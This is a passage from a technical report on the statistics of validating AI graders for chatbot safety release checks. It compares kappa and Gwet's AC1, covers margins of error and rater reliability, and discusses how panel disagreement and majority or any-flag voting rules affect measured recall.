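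A grader that flags nothing would also disagree with the panel on 40 responses and agree on 96%. Its kappa would be 0, but its AC1 would be 0.958, slightly higher than the 0.957 for the grader that finds half the violations. The same happens in the validation set of 300 responses described earlier. Kappa is 0.55 for the grader that caught 14 of 20 violations and 0 for the program that never flags anything, while AC1 is 0.92 for the grader and 0.93 for the program. A coefficient that corrects for chance can therefore still give a useless grader a high score.

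This helps explain why Meta's annotators agreed more closely on models with fewer violations. Suppose two annotators each recognise 70% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable responses, and make their mistakes independently. Their AC1 is 0.67 if 40% of the responses are violations and 0.94 if 4% are, although they are no better at spotting violations in the second case. Kappa falls from 0.54 to 0.39. Meta reported AC2 for three annotators, and plain refusals may have been easier to judge. But the high value for Llama 2-Chat would be unsurprising even if the annotators often disagreed about which of its responses were violations.

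Kappa also depends on the violation rate. The next table shows this for a grader with 90% recall and 90% specificity, with the panel's labels taken as the truth.

| Share of responses that are violations | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of the grader's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 4% | 90% | 0.38 | 0.88 | 27% |
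| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 8% |

The grader has not changed, but its flags become much less trustworthy as violations become rarer, and the fall in kappa reflects this. A developer who fills the validation set with violations and reports a kappa of 0.80 should not expect the same figure on the new version's responses. Comparing the kappas of two graders from different papers also requires knowing how common violations were in each paper's data.

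Other reliability statistics can also depend more on the responses being graded than on the grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports an example using KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no criteria are met or missed together. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no scoring errors, so the model's value of 0.52 was not evidence that it was a mediocre grader.

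### The argument over AC1

Gwet designed AC1 to address the kappa paradox, in which raters agree on almost everything but kappa is near zero. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative, and both call 118 of them positive. Only the first rater calls another five positive, and only the second calls the remaining two positive. The raters agree on 94% of the people, but kappa is −0.02, while AC1 is 0.94.

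Gwet defends AC1 with a model in which raters know the answer in most cases and guess in the rest. Only agreements that involve a guess are due to chance. If at least one of two raters is guessing between two categories, they will match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the categories, as 4π(1 − π). This is 1 if half of all ratings are "violation" and close to 0 if very few are, because raters who flag only 4% of responses are unlikely to be guessing often. Since guesses match half the time, chance agreement is half this estimate, which is the 2π(1 − π) in the formula. Gwet shows that under this model, AC1 is close to the true agreement when a category is rare, while kappa is too low.

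The model suits conscientious people who are sometimes unsure. It assumes that every rating that is not a guess is correct, which is dangerous for an automated grader. A grader that misses one kind of violation will pass, without guessing, every response that contains it, and these errors are the most likely to let an unsafe version through.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) objects to the formula itself. For two independent raters who flag responses equally often, 2π(1 − π) is the probability that they disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, so it rises as violations become rarer, while kappa falls. AC1 can come close to 1 even when the raters' verdicts are independent of each other. If two raters each call 90% of cases positive and disagree on 20%, they disagree as often as is possible at those rates, yet AC1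 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also point out that Gwet's proof of lower bias defines the "true" agreement by the same model that produced AC1. They leave open whether AC1 might have a separate use, with its own scale of interpretation.

For a release check, Vach and Gerke's argument is stronger. If "negative" in Gwet's example meant "violation", the two raters would have flagged seven responses in total and agreed on none of them. A developer would want to know that, and would be more likely to notice it from a kappa near zero than from an AC1 of 0.94. If a check can report only one coefficient, kappa is the safer choice. But the counts of shared flags, misses, false alarms and shared passes are only four numbers, and any reader can use them to calculate every coefficient, as well as recall and specificity.

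### A test of 21 graders

Studies still often report percent agreement as their main result. In one healthcare study cited by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated grading in medicine, percent agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.59. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the gap between the two on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, from nine providers, acting as graders.

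The graders picked the better of two responses on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The team also repeated runs and swapped the order of the responses to check whether the graders' choices were inconsistent or favoured one position.

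Percent agreement exceeded kappa (multiplied by 100) by an average of 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any grader on MT-Bench, 0.51, with 84.9% agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that percent agreement can greatly overstate how well a grader discriminates between responses.

The MT-Bench gap is probably too large for chance agreement alone to explain. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a course page from the University of York, shows that the gap between percent agreement and kappa is always E(1 − A)/(1 − E), where A is percent agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues put E at about one third on MT-Bench, which has three possible labels. With 85% agreement, that gives a gap of 7.5 points and a kappa of 0.78, far above the kappa values they found. Their percent agreement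 probably leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. If so, much of the gap comes from the graders' trouble with ties. On RewardBench, where there are two answers and each is equally likely to be right, the formula gives a gap of about 9 points, close to the 10.2 they reported.

Comparing results across benchmarks is more useful for validation. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 looked almost equally good on MT-Bench, with agreement of 84.1% and 84.8% and kappas of 0.47 and 0.49. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B had 66.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 95.6% and 0.88. A developer who checked both graders only against human preferences would have had little reason to choose one over the other.

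RewardBench also showed how kappa depends on the mix of labels. The standard way of loading the benchmark puts the chosen response first every time, so the correct label never varies. With this ordering, kappa was 0 for every grader, however accurate. After the team randomised the order, the same graders had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

The paper's title refers to a different problem, in which a grader gives consistent ratings that are still wrong. Qwen 3 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs on MT-Bench, the highest of the graders tested for consistency. It also had the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased grader would have split its choices evenly. Repeating a run is an easy way to find random errors, but it doesn't reveal a consistent bias.

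### How much a coefficient can move by chance

Reports often give a coefficient without a margin of error, even though the margin can be very wide when violations are rare. The simplest standard error for kappa is the square root of A(1 − A)/n, divided by 1 − E, where n is the number of responses. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of kappa. With the 1,000 responses of the rare-violation example, kappa is 0.48 plus or minus about 0.16. With 100 responses and the same proportions, it is 0.48 plus or minus about 0.50, so agreement could be almost perfect or no better than chance. This formula treats E as known. Allowing for the uncertainty in E narrows the margins here to about 0.14 and 0.44, which hardly changes the conclusion.

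AC1 has a margin of only about 0.04 with the same 100 responses, but this small margin offers little reassurance because a grader that flags nothing would get the same AC1 value.

Formulas like these work poorly when a result rests on a handful of responses. The usual alternative is resampling, or bootstrapping. From a validation set of 100 responses, a computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some responses appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these kappa values is the confidence interval. In the 100-response example, the panel and the grader both flagged only two of the same responses. About 13% of the new sets would include neither response, and kappa would then be zero or slightly negative. The interval would run from just below 0 to a little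 under 0.9.

The draws should be of whole responses, with all their ratings attached. In the check for *EUDAIMONIA*, two people labelled each of 90 responses, which gave 180 comparisons with the grader and a kappa of 0.72. Treating all 180 as independent gives a margin of about 0.10, but two people looking at the same response tend to find the same things easy or hard. Counting each response once gives about 0.15. Resampling whole responses takes account of the overlap without anyone having to guess its size. If several responses answer the same prompt, the draws should be of whole prompts. (Kappa is higher here than in the rare-violation example, despite agreement of only 86.7%, because the labels were much more evenly split.)

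Resampling responses shows how much the result depends on which responses the developer picked, but not whether three other people would have agreed to the same extent. For this, Klein also describes a method that recalculates the coefficient with each rater left out in turn. Suppose kappa among three raters is 0.48, with a margin of 0.16 from the sampling of responses, and leaving out each rater gives 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56. The combined margin is then about 0.24. This is a rough estimate with only three raters, and the method does not work with two.

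### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Many papers describe their coefficients in words. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis, compared three graders with a human consensus. It described kappas of 0.75 for Gemini and 0.68 for Qwen as "substantial" and 0.56 for Kimi as "moderate". On single criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

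The labels for kappa values come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into five bands of 0.2 each, labelled "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect" from lowest to highest, and labelled negative values "poor". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" but wanted consistent terms for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patients into four classes from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The kappas are about 0.21 and 0.30, so both results count as "fair".

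Researchers have since applied the labels to AC1, which makes them even less informative. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) used three annotators and 50 web pages to check labels from a language model. The team chose AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox and called the annotators' average of 0.80 "substantial". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of how clinicians diagnose personality disorders, shows that the choice of statistic can change the label. One pair of raters had a "moderate" kappa of 0.57 and a "substantial" AC1 of 0.76 for the same diagnoses. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use these agreement labels for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

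The labels also don't account for the margin of error. A stricter procedure, which Klein attributes to Gwet, starts with the highest label and moves down until there is a 95% probability that the true value is at that level or above. Under this procedure, the kappa of 0.48 would be labeled "fair" instead of "moderate" with 1,000 responses, and "slight" at best with 100.

Even with a precise estimate of kappa, these labels would not be suitable safety thresholds. The grader with 90% recall and 90% specificity is "substantial" when half the responses are violations, "fair" when 4% are and "slight" when 1% are. As the York course page notes, what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. For a release gate, a missed violation is usually far worse than an unnecessary review, but kappa does not account for this difference. Suppose the panel finds 40 violations in 1,000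 responses. One grader flags 20 of them and no acceptable responses. Another flags all 40, along with 38 acceptable responses. Both have a kappa of 0.66, which is "substantial". A gate that only required a minimum kappa would treat them alike, even though the first misses half the violations and the second misses none but adds 38 unnecessary reviews.

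## What disagreement among raters does to the check

Percent agreement, kappa and AC1 compare a grader with a panel, and recall and specificity also treat the panel's labels as the truth. The argument for release assumes that the panel's ratings track the safety property. Disagreement among raters weakens this assumption, but how much depends on the cause. A larger panel averages out noise, such as lapses of attention, but averaging only hides disagreement that reflects real uncertainty about the response or the standard.

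### Averaging out noise

Suppose each response has a true severity, and every rater's score equals that severity plus a random error. The reliability of a single rater is the share of the variance in their ratings that comes from real differences between responses. If that share is 0.4, the remaining 0.6 is noise. Averaging three raters leaves the variance from real differences at 0.4 and cuts the noise from 0.6 to 0.2. The reliability of the panel's average is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67.

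The Spearman-Brown formula extends this to any number of raters. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The table applies the formula to r = 0.4 and also lists the highest expected correlation between a grader and the panel's average.

| Raters | Panel reliability | Expected correlation for a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
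| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first few raters add most of the reliability, and reaching 0.9 takes 14. With three raters, a third of the variance in the panel's average is noise. That matters little for an average over hundreds of responses, but a lot for the verdict on a single response.

The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Even when both are true, high reliability means only that the panel's average is close to that of a very large pool of similar raters. If everyone in that pool overlooks the same danger, a panel can have a reliability of 0.95 and still be wrong about it.

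### Why a perfect grader scores below 1

A noisy panel makes every grader look worse than it is. The expected correlation between grader and panel equals their true correlation (the correlation between their error-free scores) multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A perfect grader that always gives the same output the same score has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1. If a panel of three raters has a reliability of 0.67, the grader's expected correlation with it is √0.67, or about 0.82. A developer who required 0.85 would probably reject this grader.

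Real graders add noise too. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents that language models acting as graders can give the same text different scores on different runs. For a grader with a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling on agreement with the same panel would be 0.77.

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling, known as the correction for attenuation, estimates what the correlation would be without the noise. An observed 0.70 against the panel of three becomes 0.70/0.82, or 0.86. The accuracy of this correction depends on the reliability estimate. If the reliability of a single rater could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.93, before allowing for sampling error in the 0.70.

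The correction can also show that rater noise explains only a small part of a grader's low correlation with human ratings. In the Japanese safety dataset AnswerCarefully, pairs of annotators had correlations of 0.56 to 0.70, which makes the reliability of a three-person average about 0.79 to 0.88. A perfect grader should have reached a correlation of around 0.9. GPT-4 reached 0.45 to 0.55, so most of the shortfall was probably due to its own errors.

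### Majority votes on yes-or-no labels

A release gate usually needs a label for each response rather than an average score, and a panel can supply one by majority vote. Suppose each of three raters mislabels a fraction p of responses, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. With p at 10%, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of responses, so the vote removes nearly three quarters of the error. With p at 30%, it is wrong on 21.6%, so the vote removes less than a third.

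Shared errors reduce the gain further. Suppose each rater still mislabels 10% of responses, but half of those errors occur on responses that fool all three raters, such as a fluent answer with a wrong drug dose. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of responses, about twice the rate with independent errors. If the raters share all their errors, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the second and third raters make the labels look confirmed without making them more accurate.

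### False violations in the panel's labels

Even a 2.8% error rate can make a check of recall unreliable when violations are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 responses are true violations, and the panel's majority is wrong on 2.8% of violations and 2.8% of acceptable responses. On average, it correctly labels about 39 of the violations and wrongly labels 27 of the 960 acceptable responses as violations. About 41% of the 66 responses it labels as violations are therefore acceptable.

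Suppose the grader is perfect, so it flags the 40 true violations and none of the other 960 responses. Measured against the panel, it appears to miss the 27 responses that the panel wrongly labeled as violations, which puts its apparent recall at 59%. With five raters who each err 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong on 0.9% of responses, and the same grader's apparent recall would be 83%.

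Assuming equal errors in both directions is pessimistic for ordinary traffic, since few raters would flag a harmless response such as a soup recipe. The assumption is more realistic for a set of risky prompts, where many acceptable responses are borderline.

A reported recall of 59% could therefore come from a perfect grader and a noisy panel, or from a bad grader and a perfect panel. The developer can find out which by giving the 27 or so disputed responses to fresh raters, preferably specialists who cannot see the earlier labels. But reviewing only the disputed responses favours the grader, because each correction can turn one of its apparent mistakes into a match, while violations that both the panel and the grader missed remain undetected. The reviewers should also rate a random sample of the responses the panel and the grader agreed on.

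### From pairwise agreement to an error rate

Few developers know how often their raters are wrong, but they can estimate it from how often the raters agree, which many do know. Two raters with error rate p give the same label if both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is (1 − p)² + p². The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The midpoint, 74%, gives a p of about 15%. A majority of three such raters would be wrong about 6% of the time. At that error rate, a perfect grader in the example with 40 violations would appear to have a recall below 40%.

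This estimate assumes that the raters err independently, and as often on violations as on acceptable responses. The second assumption matters a great deal. If half the responses in a set are violations, and raters never flag an acceptable response but miss half of the violations, two raters would agree on every acceptable response and on half of the violations, or 75% overall. Raters who err 15% of the time in both directions would show almost the same agreement. Taking the majority vote of three raters who miss half of the violations would not help, because the majority would also miss half of them.

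Agreement alone doesn't show whether raters tend to miss violations or flag ones that aren't there. To find out, the developer could mix in a few dozen responses whose labels it has carefully settled beforehand.

### How to combine a 5, a 5 and a 1

A dissenting rating may not be an error for the majority to correct, although this report has treated it as one so far. Suppose three people rate a response 5, 5 and 1 on a five-point scale where 1 and 2 are violations. The table compares four ways of combining these ratings, and does the same for a second response rated 2, 2 and 5. In the table, a mean below 2.5 counts as a violation.

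| Rule | 5, 5, 1 | 2, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67, acceptable | 3.00, acceptable |
| Median | 5, acceptable | 2, violation |
| Majority | Acceptable | Violation |
| Any flag | Violation | Violation |

The mean is the hardest rule to defend for a gate, because one enthusiastic rater can cancel out two who saw a violation. With three raters and a fixed cut-off, the median and the majority always give the same verdict. Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat used the majority rule, so a response rated 5, 5 and 1 would have passed.

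The argument for the any-flag rule is that missing a violation is usually worse than reviewing a harmless response. If each rater independently errs on 10% of responses, all three miss a violation only 0.1% of the time, but at least one wrongly flags an acceptable response 27% of the time. In the set of 1,000 responses with 40 violations, the rule would produce about 300 flags, 260 of them false. The rule also gets stricter as the panel grows. With ten such raters, it would flag 65% of acceptable responses, so a developer could lower the measured violation rate by hiring fewer raters.

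For a safety gate, the any-flag rule is best used to choose responses for a second review, and the majority vote is best used as the default label when there is no second review. Recording a short reason with each flag lets the developer take the reason for a dissent into account. If the person who gave the 1 is a pharmacist who noticed a lethal dose, that rating should override the other two. If the same person objected to the chatbot's tone, the developer can check whether the standard covers tone.

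The developer should settle on one rule before anyone compares the grader with the panel. Otherwise the developer can try all four and report the one that makes the grader look best.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Some responses have no single correct label under the instructions. Suppose a standard forbids "help with break-ins" and a chatbot explains how a common lock works. One rater may call this a violation and another may not. A third may think both verdicts are defensible but have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how such indeterminate responses affect grader validation.

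Their model of human ratings separates three causes of disagreement that a table of labels mixes together. Raters may make errors, such as overlooking a sentence. They may also interpret the task differently, however carefully they work. Finally, forced choice makes a rater who considers several options reasonable pick just one. Adding raters averages out errors, and clearer instructions can reduce forced-choice effects, but neither will necessarily remove a real difference of interpretation.

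The alternative to forced choice is a response-set rating, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, they can mark "violation", "acceptable" or both. Suppose 100 people rate the answer about locks, and under forced choice 30 pick "violation" and 70 pick "acceptable". If 30% of those 70 also consider "violation" reasonable, then 51 of the 100 do in total. Forced choice would produce the same 70–30 split, which looks like a clear pass, whether or not any of the 70 also considered "violation" reasonable.

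The way raters settle doubtful cases can lead a developer to choose the wrong grader. Suppose a set of 1,000 responses contains 40 clear violations, 60 responses that could reasonably go either way and 900 that are clearly acceptable. The raters choose "acceptable" whenever they are in doubt. Grader A flags 30 of the clear violations and nothing else, so it matches the panel on 99% of responses. Grader B flags all 40 clear violations and all 60 doubtful responses, so it matches on only 94%. A also has the higher kappa, at 0.85 compared with 0.55 for B. Yet if the standard is meant to cover anything that could reasonably count as a violation, B is the better grader, because it catches all 100 such responses while A misses 70 of them.

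Guerdan and colleagues tested how much such choices can hurt performance, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models as graders. They picked the best grader by various measures of agreement, then checked how well it performed in use. The worst graders picked using forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the grader picked using response-set ratings.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the tests in more detail. The graders had two jobs: deciding which outputs to block, and estimating what share of outputs had some property, as a grader that measures a violation rate does. In one task, on the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on a common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased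 the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points.

The 31% is the worst case and depends partly on assumptions. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so the team had to assume how often people who picked one option would also have accepted the other, and tried a range of values. The team could estimate this more easily for the graders by having them rate both ways. On fluency, the estimated probability that a grader that had picked the negative option would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Graders therefore differ widely in how they settle doubtful cases. The effect on a safety check is less certain, because many of the tasks concerned qualities such as relevance and factual consistency.

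Most developers have the resources for the remedies. They can add a "both are reasonable" option, with instructions on when to use it, or collect response-set ratings from the start, though these require more thought from each rater. A developer that already has forced-choice ratings can have people rate a small subset in both ways. In the experiments, 100 such pairs of ratings worked almost as well as complete response-set data.

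The developer still has to decide how a doubtful response counts towards the limit. Reporting the violation rate twice, once with all the doubtful responses counted as violations and once with none, shows the effect of that decision. In the example, the two rates would be 10% and 4%.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Expert raters do not necessarily agree more than other people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. They used the same written criteria and scored eight aspects of safety and quality on five-point scales. Their agreement was low, with intraclass correlations between 0.087 and 0.295 across those aspects.

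If these are the reliabilities of a single psychiatrist, the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the aspect. A perfect grader's expected correlation with that average would be between 0.47 and 0.75. Raising the reliability to 0.9 would take 22 psychiatrists for the most reliably rated aspect and 95 for the least.

A low intraclass correlation can arise because raters see things differently or because the responses are all about equally good, which leaves little real variation to detect. But these psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, with gaps of up to 1.69 points between raters. On one aspect, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Random errors alone would tend to give a value near zero, whereas a negative value can arise when one rater is regularly stricter than another.

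Interviews with the psychiatrists supported this reading. One gave priority to safety, another to keeping the person engaged in the conversation, and the third to the person's cultural background. Disagreement was greatest on responses about suicide and self-harm and smallest on those about ADHD. If a developer reported only one coefficient for the whole set, readers would not see that agreement was weakest on the topic where a wrong answer could be fatal.

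Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither combining the ratings nor hiring more raters can resolve such differences. A much larger panel would, however, give a stable estimate of psychiatrists' average opinion and show how common each approach is, which three people cannot. It would not settle which approach the chatbot should follow. If one psychiatrist thinks a reply should direct the user to emergency services at once and another thinks this would drive the user away, the average of their ratings describes neither view. A grader trained to match that average would apply a standard that no psychiatrist on the panel holds.

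### What three people out of 104 would miss

Studies with very large panels can show what a small panel misses. For one part of the DICES dataset (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Most such projects collect three to five.

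Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, biases and other problems, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This is an any-flag rule applied to questions instead of people, and it has the same weakness. A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions, at random, would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe.

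With so many raters, one can calculate how much the result depends on which three a developer picks. Suppose 40% of a large pool would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe 35% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. A grader that disagreed with one panel about this conversation could therefore easily agree with another.

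*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studies this problem using data from DICES, among other sources. It resamples raters as well as items, and finds that ignoring variation among raters makes results look more statistically significant than they are. Collecting more ratings for each item was an efficient way to compensate. The method requires a record of who gave each rating, which public benchmarks often omit. A developer running its own check can easily keep one.

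A small panel can also leave out whole groups. The 104 raters included 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian, 25 White and 13 multiracial people. Suppose all the Black raters, and nobody else, recognised a conversation as demeaning. If a developer drew three raters at random, the panel would have no Black rater 47% of the time and exactly one, who would be outvoted, 41% of the time. The majority would call the conversation unsafe only 12% of the time, although 22% of the pool saw the problem. A rule that treats a conversation as unsafe if any rater flags it would catch this one 53% of the time.

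That example assumes complete agreement within a group, but actual agreement is far lower. *GRASP* (2023), a method for analysing disagreement between groups, found that race and ethnicity were the only groupings in this data with significant effects on their own. Gender mattered only in combination with them, and some combinations with age were too small to test. Latine women were among the groups it reports as most cohesive, yet on a chance-corrected measure their agreement was 0.238 with one another and 0.199 with everyone else. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals rather than groups, so the opinion of one Latine woman on a panel would not represent Latine women in general.

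Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on more than 100,000 comparisons of AI models, similarly reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge the models. Those comparisons concern general preferences, so demographic differences could be larger when people rate something like racial insults.

Broad categories can hide some of these differences. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected safety ratings of AI-generated images, divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.03 for Generation Z as a whole and 1.38 for its Black members. A panel balanced only by age would look diverse but could easily leave out the more distinct view of Black Generation Z raters.

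The comparison with experts in DICES is more worrying for a developer. One in-house trust and safety expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true.

Random error cannot explain a gap of that size, since it would largely cancel out among 104 people. The in-house experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied rules that the crowd did not know, or recognised harms that it overlooked. Hiring more raters of either kind would not settle which labels to use, because that depends on the purpose of the release gate. The expert labels are the better standard if the gate enforces company policy, and the crowd labels are better if it is supposed to reflect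 how users see the conversation. Under a policy gate, a grader that matched the crowd perfectly would pass many violations.

Experts who follow the same guidelines may well agree more than the psychiatrists did. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that an average of 4.09 out of five experts gave the same safety rating to a generated image. That is better agreement than there was between demographic groups of ordinary raters, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because when four experts agree and one differs, only six of the ten possible pairs match.

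### Discussing and discarding disputed items

If raters disagree because one misread something, discussion should help. *TASTE*, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, tested this with ten researchers. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair. This is a sound design, because two people who have just talked to each other may agree only because one persuaded the other.

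Agreement rose from 53% before the discussions to 68% after them, but the second figure covers only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Without that filter, agreement fell slightly after discussion, to 49%. With the filter but without discussion, it was 59%. The 68% figure is based on 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, and with samples of this size, the difference between 59% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

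Requiring the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points raised agreement further, from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, but left fewer than 20 pairs. The 77% estimate for the finished benchmark also covers pairs that answered different questions. A more conventional calculation also gave 83% agreement, but Baig and colleagues could apply it to only 50 of the benchmark's 92 pairs.

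The transcripts suggest why discussion had a limited effect. Misreading, confusing text and unfamiliarity with earlier research accounted for 32% of the disagreements, and discussion can often resolve those. But even well-informed people can still disagree after a long discussion if they have different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise (23% of disagreements), or different views on what makes a proposal valuable (21%).

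Discarding disputed items is reasonable for this benchmark, which is meant to test whether models can recognise clear differences in quality. In a safety check, discarding them changes what the developer can claim. Suppose a validation set contains 40 violations, all confirmed by specialists, and the original raters disagreed about 25 of them. The grader catches 14 of the 15 undisputed violations and 10 of the 25 disputed ones. Its recall is 93% if the developer discards the disputed responses, but 60% on the full set.

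The higher figure is a fair measure only of how well the grader recognises violations that everybody recognises. But the new model will also give responses that people would dispute, and the release gate has to count those too. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest that in mental health, discarding disputed items would remove responses about suicide and self-harm more often than any others. A developer who discards disputed items should therefore report how many there were and how the grader labelled them. Asking raters how confident they are is useful whether or not disputed items are discarded, because it shows which labels need a second look.

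### What the level of human agreement permits

When raters agree closely on both violations and acceptable responses, a developer can treat the majority label as a working standard and measure the grader's recall and specificity against it. If the grader often disagrees with the panel, the grader is most likely wrong. However, the raters may all share the same mistake. Adding more raters of the same kind will not reveal it, so someone with different knowledge should check a sample of the responses that every rater passed.

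Moderate agreement still supports comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, provided the same people rate both without knowing which is which. Their random errors largely cancel out over many responses, and a rater who is always strict will be strict with both. Testing a version against an absolute limit is harder. It helps to calculate the violation rate under both the majority rule and the any-flag rule. If the new version meets the limit either way, the raters' disagreement does not affect the decision. If it passes only under the majority rule, the developer needs to examine the responses that some raters flagged but a majority did not.

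When agreement among raters is close to zero, a match or mismatch between grader and panel provides almost no evidence about safety. Before paying for more ratings, the developer has to find out why the raters disagree. If the responses were all of similar quality, a more varied set may solve the problem. If the instructions were vague, the raters can help rewrite them and then rate fresh responses. If the raters hold different principles, as the psychiatrists did, somebody has to choose a standard and say whose it is. Until the cause of the disagreement is dealt with, the developer has nothing to validate the grader against, though the panel may still agree on narrower questions, such as whether a reply to a suicidal user mentions a crisis line.

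No single coefficient separates these cases, because how much rater error is tolerable depends on the limit being tested. If a panel's majority labels wrongly flag 2.8% of acceptable responses, the errors would have little effect on a test of whether a model fails less than 25% of the time. But with a limit of 1%, the same labels would fail a model that had no violations.

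## Testing whether a grader can replace a rater

When raters disagree with one another, no grader can match them all, so one way to judge a grader's level of agreement is to compare it with a person's. A grader that agreed 73% of the time with the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's responses would look mediocre as a copy of the panel, but about as good as another clinician, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement rates don't measure the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, which matters most for a release gate.

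Several recent statistical tests give a yes-or-no answer on whether a grader is at least as good as one more rater. Instead of deciding what agreement score is high enough, the developer has to decide how much worse than a person the grader may be.

### A margin for being slightly worse

A non-inferiority test checks whether one thing is worse than another by less than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose a typical rater matches the other panel members on 80% of responses, and the developer would accept a grader up to 5 points worse because it is much cheaper. The grader passes if the whole confidence interval for its match rate lies above 75%. A grader with a match rate of 79% and an interval from 76% to 82% passes. With fewer responses, the interval might run from 70% to 88%, and a grader with the same match rate would fail.

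Too little data therefore counts against the grader, whereas in an ordinary significance test it would help the grader. A small sample usually produces "no significant difference" between a grader and a rater, which is easy to misread as proof that they are equally good.

An equivalence test adds an upper limit. Here the interval would have to lie between 75% and 85%, so a grader that matched the panel 92% of the time would fail. This suits a researcher who wants a grader to imitate people, including the ways they differ, but a developer checking a release has no reason to reject a grader for being better than a typical rater.

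### The Alternative Annotator Test

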